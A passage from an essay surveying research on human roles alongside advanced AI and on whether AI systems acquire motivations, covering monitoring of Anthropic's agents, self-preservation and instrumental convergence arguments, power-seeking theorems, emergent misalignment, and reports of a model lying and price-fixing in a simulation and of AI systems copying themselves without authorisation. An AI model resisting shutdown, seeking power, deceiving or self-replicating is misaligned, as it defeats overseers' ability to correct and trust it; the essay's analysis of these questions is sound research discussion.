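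An article in The Conversation in February 2026 went further and called the comparison between AI and human intelligence a "category error", arguing in part that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate. That claim is out of date, because developers now run teams of agents that divide up a problem and exchange results. Evans and colleagues' argument does not depend on it. They describe agents that copy themselves, give each copy part of a task and then combine the results.

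The descriptive claim is a good objection to comparing an AI system with a single person, but it doesn't imply that a superintelligence must include people. If groups are the right comparison, a group made up only of AI systems is a candidate too. Genewein and colleagues already require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. We can't settle from history whether a mixed group would beat an all-AI one, because until recently every group that did science was human. Evans and colleagues themselves expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions.

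### Debate inside one model

The main experimental evidence for this account comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to closely related models without the reasoning training. They then used a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check each chain of thought for four habits of conversation: asking a question and answering it, switching viewpoint, disagreeing, and reconciling two views.

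The reasoning models showed these habits far more often, even after the researchers adjusted for text length. The share of chains with a question and an answer was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its counterpart, and 46 points higher for QwQ-32B. The researchers also had Gemini count the different voices in each chain. They tested this ability on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true number. It matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

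Conversation might accompany good reasoning without causing it, so Kim and colleagues tried to produce conversation artificially. They used a model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and a puzzle called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that tends to occur with words such as "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening this pattern raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

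The researchers had picked that pattern by hand from 32,768. Strengthening a random conversational pattern raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. About a third of the chosen pattern's occurrences were outside conversation, and strengthening it made the model check its result against the target nearly six more times per puzzle. More checking should help in a game where you can check every answer with arithmetic, whether or not the checking resembles a conversation. But in their statistical analysis, the researchers attributed only about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits, so something else in the pattern may also matter.

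They also trained a base model with 3 billion parameters by RL on the same game, rewarding correct answers and a set format but not conversation. Over 250 steps, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it increasingly questioned and contradicted itself. Before RL, they trained other copies on either dialogues between characters or single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps of RL, the copies trained on dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, and the single-voice copies solved 28%. The advantage was mainly a head start, because the model trained on neither eventually caught up. With a second model, the gap was larger and lasted longer, with accuracies of 40% and 18% after 150 steps.

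Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments that changed the structure used small models, mostly on an arithmetic game. Even if the claim holds for the largest models, it does little to show that people are needed, because one model supplied all the voices. A machine that can argue usefully with itself has less need of people to argue with. People could still contribute knowledge that the voices lack. An internal debate can catch an arithmetic mistake, but not a false belief about ulcers that every voice shares. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether such a model simulates a group or a mind that is itself simulating a group.

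### People with better tools

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control. They think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate and replace it with "capability", which is what a system can do, and "power", which is how much it can change the world around it. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they use this distinction to try to rebut the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. In their view, more and more human work would consist of directing and controlling AI.

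Narayanan gave the newest version of the argument in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He claims that people are limited by their learning and tools, not their biology, in the vast majority of tasks. He argues that a visitor from the ancient past would find a modern engineer superintelligent, although their brains are much the same. He sees AI as one more tool, so better AI makes people more capable too. He thinks the contest that matters is between people using AI and AI acting alone, and that people using AI can win.

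He adds that some limits apply to any intelligence. Nobody will forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks have similar limits and that people are already close to them. Other work is delayed by steps outside the computer, such as clinical trials that need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

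His main example is software engineering. By his estimate, writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and answering for the result. If AI cut the coding time to zero and nothing else changed, the most that the whole job could speed up is

$$\frac{1}{1-\tfrac13} = 1.5 \text{ times}$$

This limit holds only while AI stays out of the other two thirds. Narayanan expects people to keep that work for now, partly because agents are unreliable. People can leave an agent to do its tasks if it completes the same 70% every time, but they have to check everything if it fails at random on 30% of its attempts. His team tested models that three leading companies released over roughly two years, and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

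He also named creativity as a barrier, with a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-constructed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which may be harder to treat as a narrow exception. But the view does not depend on AI models stalling. After GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who had adopted their view because of that disappointment might have misunderstood it.

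The comparison with electricity is weaker. Factories took about 40 years to gain the full benefit of electric power because owners had to rearrange the building, the work and the training around it. Narayanan expects the same with AI. But AI, unlike electricity, can help with the redesign by suggesting a new layout and writing the training manual. A critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may come gradually at first but says it does not follow that the technology is normal. Narayanan says his framework applies unless something like recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build their own successors, makes the future unlike the past.

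In his race, people with AI need never do worse than the AI alone, because they can give it the whole task and accept its answer. But a tie of that kind requires no contribution from them. To win, they have to recognise when the AI is wrong or supply something it lacks, quickly enough to justify the wait.

### Services and research partners

Eric Drexler proposed an earlier version of the mixed system in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources, which he called comprehensive AI services. For a new bridge, one service might propose designs, another might test them for wind, and a third might estimate their cost. The city's engineers would then choose a design. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could automate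 AI research, and the collection as a whole could reach superintelligent performance without any single agent pursuing broad goals of its own.

In Drexler's proposal, people could use superintelligence as a collection of separate services. Today, a single general model does many of the jobs he assigned to different services, though a company can still limit each copy of the model to one task. But the work is delayed whenever a person has to carry results from one service to the next, so the company has a reason to let an agent connect them. The combined system may then be unbounded, even if each service is still bounded.

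In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta AI researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster (2025) argue that developers should train AI systems to do research with people. They accept that AI will eventually surpass people by a large margin on every measure. But they say that, for now, people and AI are good at quite different things, and AI isn't ready to improve itself unaided. A system that tried might also pursue a badly specified goal, such as a version of "solving AI" that ignored human needs. They conclude that joint research would be faster and safer.

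They also note that AI models improve at the skills developers target, as they did with coding. They want tests and training data for collaboration at every stage of research, including choosing the problem, designing the experiment and working out what went wrong. Their goal is "co-superintelligence", in which AI also helps people exceed their present knowledge and abilities. They contrast this with Silver and Sutton's agents, which would design and run experiments by themselves.

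Weston and Foerster's argument about speed holds only for a limited time, because they expect AI to outpace people "in more and more dimensions", and at some point waiting for a human colleague would slow the research down. Their argument about safety could hold for longer, since people might still notice that a project was heading somewhere they did not want to go. They want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making, but they do not argue that competition would preserve that role. They also present no experiment comparing a laboratory that follows their approach with one that automates as much as it can.

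### What people add to a machine's work

Chess has the longest record of such partnerships. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a match in 1998 in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs running several chess programs beat teams that included grandmasters to win an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. The amateurs were better at directing the programs and comparing their suggestions. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with computers could matter more than a strong player or a strong machine.

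The advantage shrank as the programs improved and left people fewer mistakes to correct. In correspondence chess, where the rules let players use programs and spend days on a move, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. Both sides play almost without error, so neither a stronger program nor a wiser person can gain much. Chess shows that the human contribution can fade within a couple of decades. But chess is unusual because the goal never changes and there is a limit to how well anyone can play, whereas researchers can always move on to harder problems.

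People can also learn from a machine that has overtaken them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (Schut et al., 2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, and tested whether four top grandmasters could learn them. The grandmasters tried positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions that used the same concepts. Four players are too few to measure the size of the effect. The result fits Narayanan's point that what people have learned often limits them more than their biology does. But a grandmaster who has learned one of AlphaZero's concepts still plays worse than AlphaZero, so the study does not show that such a player would improve the program's moves.

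Outside chess, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average the combination beat the people but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Two of the tasks they discuss show how it can go either way:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
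| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, people were good enough to know when to trust the AI and when to overrule it, but with the reviews, they overruled it too often when it was right. Across the experiments, combinations likewise tended to gain when people were better at the task than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Combinations also did better at creating something than at choosing between options. The experiments all date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's models, which are better than people at many more tasks.

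An experiment just after that period had a similar result in medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to work through difficult cases and gave half of the doctors access to OpenAI's GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors were not trained to use the model, so using it better might have closed some of the gap between their scores and GPT-4's.

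*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a study of 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble working on new product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as a team of two without it. This shows that AI can stand in for a colleague, but the study had no group in which AI worked alone, so it couldn't measure what the person added.

Everyday use suggests that people now contribute more to deciding what to do than to doing it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. The more people knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. This is good evidence that expertise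 changes how people use an agent, but weaker evidence that the agent needs an expert, since nobody ran the same projects with Claude making the plans.

### AI research as a test case

AI companies are a good place to look for the human contribution, because they use the newest models and have strong reasons to automate. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic used, developed by Epoch AI, an AI system leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. One level down, it does large parts of the task under close human direction. These two levels together covered more than 90% of the work, so people were still directing Claude closely in roughly two thirds of it.

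Soni also reports, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured. Full autonomy would mean finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, then building, testing and deploying the solution without human involvement. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models did the rating. The estimate describes how people and Claude divided the work, but it doesn't measure how much worse, if at all, the results would have been without the supervisors.

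METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia, an online summary of its findings, METR judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping human researchers. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training by itself. This supports Weston and Foerster's belief that joint work is the faster route, at least at Anthropic in late 2026.

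Researchers often say that what they still contribute is taste, meaning good judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests AI models for this judgement using proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals and includes only pairs where the researchers felt confident and the two scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

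Baig and colleagues estimate 77% for people. They took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in another discussion pair and checked whether those scores put the two proposals in the same order. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Each model's margin of error is about ten points either way, so the test can't rank the models. Nearly all of them were statistically close to guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

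Those results are limited because the test measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the projects in the 92 pairs to see which turned out better. A model could get a low score because it had poor judgement or because it was right where the researchers were wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model had used little computation and had no web search. The researchers and the model might both have judged differently with more time.

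*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals written by AI with papers that people published in 2026. Six models read the research literature as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The models chose similar tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals lower, with the largest gap in their chance of success. The ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that they were weaker and not just ahead of their time. Here too the experts were predicting success, so they could have given a low rating to a strange idea that would have worked.

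A third result favours the machine. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the researcher had. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports scores of 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. It describes these as the share of cases where Claude "matched" the researcher's judgement, in which case the rise would show growing agreement. If the scores instead count the cases where Claude's choice was better, Claude had overtaken the researchers at moments they found hard. Choosing the next step is a narrower skill than choosing the project, so Claude could do the first well and still choose projects poorly.

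### When the human share becomes nominal

Critics object that people can remain in a mixed system long after they have stopped making a difference. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to approve every treatment plan that an AI system writes. At first she corrects one plan in ten. A few years later she corrects one in a thousand, and half of her corrections are mistakes. The hospital still formally has a human–machine system, and she is still legally responsible, but patients would do just as well without her. The essay *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises a related doubt about whether systems that think much as people do but may only give advice can be called normal technology.

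The monitoring of Anthropic's agents shows how little of a large system people can inspect. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review and passes about 50 of them to people. People therefore depend on other AI systems to choose what they look at. Human oversight need not be nominal, however, because researchers also see the results of the work they assign.

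The usual reply is that people still choose the goals. However well the hospital's system plans treatment, someone has to decide whether a terminally ill patient wants more months of life or fewer side effects. Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that language models have no goals of their own and get their goals from users' prompts. If so, people have to supply the goals even when they contribute nothing to achieving them.

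But people's choice of goals can also become nominal. A patient who doesn't understand the options will probably take the one the system describes most favourably. A research director who asks an AI system for an agenda, a way to score the results and a recommendation may choose very little. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere found that more than half of about 250,000 conversations with Claude involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). People can delegate a task and still control its purpose, but they have fewer chances to notice if that purpose shifts.

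Narayanan shares this worry. He advises against using agents as black boxes and describes a "dependence spiral", in which people hand over tasks they have not mastered and then lose what skill they had. He also opposes automatic peer review because it would give AI systems control over the direction of science. He thinks a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would already be a catastrophe, even if the AI were well aligned. His claim that people can win the race therefore depends on policy and how they choose to work, as well as on what AI can do.

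Researchers could measure the human contribution to results directly, by scoring the same system with and without its people:

$$\text{human contribution} = S(\text{people and AI}) - S(\text{AI alone})$$

Both versions would need the same tasks, deadline and budget, and graders who didn't know which version produced each result. The budget matters because money spent on people could buy computation instead. Suppose a laboratory's researchers and agents together solve 60 problems out of 100, and the agents alone solve 50. If the agents could solve 58 when the laboratory spent the researchers' salaries on more computing power, the people would add two problems, not ten. Under the "human obsolescence" definition that Genewein and colleagues considered, the AI would count as superintelligent once this difference was close to zero.

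Most of the evidence so far lacks either a score for AI alone or a score for people and AI working together. The Procter & Gamble study did not test AI alone, and Anthropic's 26% figure includes neither score. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments that have both, but these used old models and mostly short tasks. A company that already runs 30,000 agents could give some projects to agents alone and others to people working with agents, compare the outcomes a year later, and repeat the comparison with each new model.

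That score can't show whether people really choose the goals, because someone has to decide what counts as a good result before anyone can calculate the score. Researchers could test this separately by planting proposals that score well but clearly conflict with what the laboratory's directors say they want, then counting how many the directors reject.

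## The view that AI systems have no motivation beyond assigned tasks

Suppose an engineer tells an AI model that the company will switch it off, and the model replies that it does not want that. Some researchers do not take the reply as evidence that the model wants to keep running. One argument is that machines lack the evolutionary history that gave animals their drives. A second is that a system pursues only what its designers and users specify. A third is that the wish belongs to a character the model is playing.

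On this view, AI systems can still plan. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes two meanings of "goal". An animal's goals are drives that persist across situations, including a deep impulse to preserve itself. A program's goal is a narrow target in one context, such as a navigation app's goal of reaching the airport. Boudry thinks AI systems have only the second kind, and that forecasts of AI domination implicitly rely on the first.

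### Drives without ancestors

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker have long argued that the desire to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Heylighen bases his version on the fact that living things must keep working to stay alive. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, whereas a river in a drought does nothing to refill itself. Natural selection removed the animals that did not look for water or that ate poisonous berries. Competition for food and mates similarly favoured animals that tried to dominate their rivals. A chatbot has no such past, and Heylighen expects that if its data centre lost power, it would stop without trying to restore the supply.

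In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Eric Drexler, who proposed comprehensive AI services, compares natural selection with the selection of AI systems. Every ancestor of a living animal survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else the animal can do. AI developers select parameters, designs and training methods for how well the system performs tasks, not for its own survival. Drexler considers this closer to the breeding of dogs and cattle, which made the animals more useful to people and less fit for the wild.

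On this account, the model's reply to the engineer imitates its training text, which was written by people who wanted to go on living. Heylighen adds that a model's parameters don't change when it writes that it feels anxious. If the user deletes the conversation, no trace of the anxiety remains.

But a model that learns to write like people may also learn to act as if it had human drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating these drives could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, which doesn't serve the user's goal. Heylighen expects human text to do more good than harm, because most authors write what their readers will find morally acceptable. He says that models have "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values. But an acquired preference can still be stable across situations, as punctuality is in some people.

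Training also selects among behaviours. Suppose a coding agent works on machines that sometimes shut down before a job finishes. In some attempts the agent happens to take a step that keeps the machine running, and those attempts pass the tests more often. RL will strengthen that step along with the rest of the successful attempt. After thousands of such tasks, the agent might have a general habit of preventing interruptions, although nobody rewarded survival directly.

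Drexler accepts that RL can lead to self-preserving behaviour. He calls this "contingent" because it follows from particular training choices, which developers can change, whereas a foundational drive would be much harder to counter. He also notes that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. These points are a reasonable answer to the view that capable AI must have dangerous drives, but they give less support to the claim that existing systems have none.

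Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI systems, because the people selecting them have foresight and prefer docile ones. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) object in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it. A company that then runs a million tasks a day should expect ten such failures daily. Boudry replies that dog breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But a developer's mistake is present in every copy of the model, whereas breeders' mistakes affected a few animals at a time.

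Both sides agree that the argument would fail if AI systems began to reproduce and compete without human control. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) calls this the "ecosystem" scenario, as opposed to the "breeder" one, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing agents that can replicate themselves. The two sides disagree about how close this scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other software. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve, but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

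An agent that acted to keep its own power on when its task did not require this would contradict Heylighen's prediction, although it could be imitating people. To rule out imitation, researchers could look for the same behaviour in a system that learned entirely by trial and error, without any human text. That system could not have acquired the drive from biological evolution or from human writing.

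### Nothing to do between requests

The argument from design, which does not depend on where drives come from, starts with the fact that a language model computes only while it is processing an input. Boudry writes that without a request such systems will "sit there impassively until the end of time". Drexler uses the term "responsive agency" for a system that applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He accepts Bostrom's argument that self-preservation would help with almost any final goal, but points out that it applies only to systems that act on such goals, not to those that merely reason about them.

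On this view, the model's reply to the engineer would depend on its task. If she had asked for a report by morning, being switched off would leave the report unfinished, and its objection to being switched off should disappear once she has the report. If there was no task, a defender of the view would look for something in the developer's instructions or the conversation that called for the reply.

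In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) go further. They argue that words such as "goal" and "belief" are human interpretations of a long series of mathematical operations, and that "agentic" systems only give the impression of agency. However, saying that a chess program is "protecting its king" is also a human interpretation of mathematical operations, and it helps people predict many of the program's moves. Boudry quotes a reply in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends talk of AI drives on similar grounds. He answers that the group assumes each system's tendencies are coherent enough to treat it as a single agent. Researchers can test that assumption by checking whether a model favours the same outcomes in unrelated tasks.

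A more serious difficulty for the design argument is that instructions are never complete, so something in the model has to settle what they leave open. A request for a cheap flight does not specify whether to accept a 5 a.m. departure, or whether to lie about the passenger's age to get a discount. Heylighen similarly argues that even with only 24 criteria for shopping, such as price, safety and beauty, nobody could say exactly how much weight each one should have.

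Heylighen's answer is that the model fills these gaps with values it absorbed from human writing. He imagines asking a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. In Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, a superintelligence with this goal turns people into paperclips. Heylighen thinks a language model would never suggest it, because it chooses each step for being plausible in context and does not calculate which plan yields the most paperclips. It could not do that calculation anyway. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are

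$$10{,}000^{500} = 10^{2000}$$

possible answers of 500 words, far too many for any computer to score.

However, a system can find a harmful option without examining every option, just as a chess program can win while ignoring most legal moves. Some harmful steps are also plausible given what humans have written. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. The model fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, as some human managers have done. Heylighen allows for such cases. His example is a model that tries to save a user's job by blackmailing the user's boss, and he expects developers to prevent obvious wrongs of this kind with further training.

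Defenders of this view can fairly say that Claude was still pursuing the profit it had been told to pursue. Stronger evidence against them would be a model that favoured one outcome across many unrelated tasks, did worse at those tasks as a result, or kept pursuing that outcome after the tasks had ended. It matters less that a model does nothing between requests, because an operator can send it a new input every minute, and what it does then depends on tendencies it learned in training. Heylighen's own answer also somewhat weakens their case, because values that guide a model in every task, and that it learned from the text it was trained on rather than from an instruction, are close to being motivations.

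### The character who does the wanting

To continue a story, a model has to represent what its characters want. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a base model completed a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. David gives her a lukewarm reference. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many such characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Murray Shanahan and his co-authors, who in 2023 described chatbots as playing roles.

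The idea explains some puzzling results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest that the training was evidence about the Assistant's character, since a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. The same training did not have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code, because writing such code on request does not suggest malice.

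In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded this goal, but making paperclips is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

The reply to the engineer has a similar explanation. Fiction contains many machines like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills to avoid being disconnected, and very few that are comfortable with being turned off. When a model's character is an AI, the model may therefore predict that the character will object. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about better-behaved AI to the training data. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, which found that more descriptions of good AI behaviour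 in pretraining improved the finished assistant's behaviour, while more descriptions of bad behaviour worsened it.

A character that acts through tools still has real effects. An actor who plays a poisoner harms nobody because the poison is a prop, but a model that plays a swindler with access to a bank account can transfer real money. Boudry acknowledges that even the appearance of deception can be worrying, though he denies that self-interest lies behind it. The defenders' better reply is that a character should be easier to change than a drive. The insecure code results support this, since rewording the requests was enough to prevent the harm, but they also show how easily narrow training can change a character for the worse.

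Role-play therefore does more to explain where a system's motivation comes from than to show that it has none. If the Assistant reliably wants something and its wants determine what the system does, the system has a stable tendency towards it. Marks and colleagues themselves think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals and preferences, but they are unsure whether the underlying model has any of its own. At one extreme, the model could be like an operating system, running the character neutrally. At the other, it could be an alien agent that uses the character as a mask. In between, a model that has learned to keep users engaged might switch between characters until one holds a user's attention, even if no character has that aim.

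One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences appear when the Assistant is not speaking. Researchers wrote a user message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, then had the model continue the message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the finished model consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model was close to even. This could mean that the model itself has acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's traits carry over when the model writes as other speakers.

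A goal that stayed the same while the model played characters with quite different aims would be strong evidence against the role-play argument. So would a goal that no character in human writing would plausibly have. Marks and colleagues expect that much more RL could make such goals more likely, but they did not find that their account predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when RL training grew substantially.

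### Building a predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, treats the absence of goals in AI as something engineers have to achieve. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that goal-seeking AI is possible and could cause an irreversible loss of human control. They warn that an agent might learn a goal that appears to match the intended one during training but differs from it, and that even an AI trained to imitate people could acquire their instinct for survival. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world without trying to change it.

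The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, data}) = \sum_{\text{theories}} P(\text{theory}\mid\text{data})\;P(\text{answer}\mid\text{theory, question})$$

Suppose the evidence gives a 70% probability that stomach acid causes a patient's ulcer and a 30% probability that bacteria do. If antibiotics would cure 10% of such patients under the first theory and 80% under the second, the system would report a 31% chance of a cure.

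The training data would also separate what people say from what is true. The system would treat "I do not want to be switched off" as something someone wrote, without adopting the wish as its own. Bengio and colleagues would keep the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world, so that it could not score better by making its predictions come true. If a forecast might influence an election, the system could instead predict the result in an imagined world where the system does not exist.

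Such a system could help scientists choose experiments or check the actions of AI agents. Before an agent installed a software update, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm, and a separate rule would block the update if that probability was too high.

If the proposal works, it supports Drexler's claim that high capability does not require autonomous goals. He argues that one safe design is enough to refute the view that all sufficiently capable AI will be dangerous. But the proposal's success would be little evidence about the agents that companies already sell, which developers train by rewarding results.

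*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later paper from Bengio's project, gives a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and training would not directly reward this. The proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce. The paper argues for this assumption but does not prove it, and critics of the no-motivation view dispute a similar claim.

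The paper also acknowledges that people could build the predictor into an agent. A company could ask it which of a hundred possible actions would most increase profits, carry out that action, and ask again the next day. The system as a whole would then pursue profits, even though the predictor would have no interest in them.

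## The view that training can produce goals nobody assigned

An AI system could end up with unassigned goals in two ways. An assigned goal might lead to others, because a system has to keep running to finish its task. Or training might leave the system with a different goal from the one its developers intended. The two can combine, since a system with the wrong goal would also have a reason to keep running.

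### Goals that serve other goals

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that a few instrumental goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. An agent told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches it off. An agent told to make paperclips will make fewer if someone changes its goal to making stamps. Money, information and computing power would help with either task. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that most of these instrumental goals are forms of power, meaning the ability to achieve one's goals. Instrumental convergence does not assume a survival instinct, so the fact that AI systems did not evolve does not refute it.

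Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can either keep running, which leaves three possible outcomes open, or shut down, which leaves only one. If we don't know what the agent wants, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, there is a three in four chance that its best choice is to keep running.

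The theorem applies to any set of values and counts the ways of rearranging them among the outcomes. It does not require the outcomes to be equally likely. If an agent values the four outcomes at 10, 5, 3 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign those numbers to the outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better to keep running. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" goals favour an action, they mean most of these rearrangements.

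They measure an agent's power by how well it could do on average across many possible goals. In simplified form,

$$\text{Power}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{goals}}\Big[\max_{o\ \text{reachable from}\ s} \text{value}(o)\Big]$$

where s is the agent's current situation and o is an outcome it can still reach. If the values are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent with one outcome left has a power of 0.5, and an agent with three has a power of 0.75.

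In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost ends the game and freezes the screen, while avoiding the ghost leaves thousands of other possibilities open. So for most ways of assigning value to what happens on the screen, the best long-run strategy avoids being caught immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents following such strategies would tend to avoid shutdown. They acknowledge that their proof covers only perfect strategies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that trained systems are rarely perfect. They conjecture but do not prove that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

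### From keeping options open to taking control

Something can be useful to an agent without being worth the effort of getting it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many goals but take more time than most people think it is worth. To find out what an agent would choose, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly drawn desires and works out which actions would be rational for her.

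Gallow finds three biases. Sia leans towards actions that preserve her desires, towards actions that give her more choices later, and towards actions that leave less to chance. The last of these has a simple mathematical cause. If P(W) is the probability that an action leads to outcome W, the spread of the action's expected value across Sia's possible desires is proportional to

$$\lVert P \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P(W)^2}$$

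This is 1 for an action with a certain outcome and 0.5 for an action with four equally likely outcomes. The average of four random values tends to fall near the middle of their range, so the certain action is more often either the best or the worst choice.

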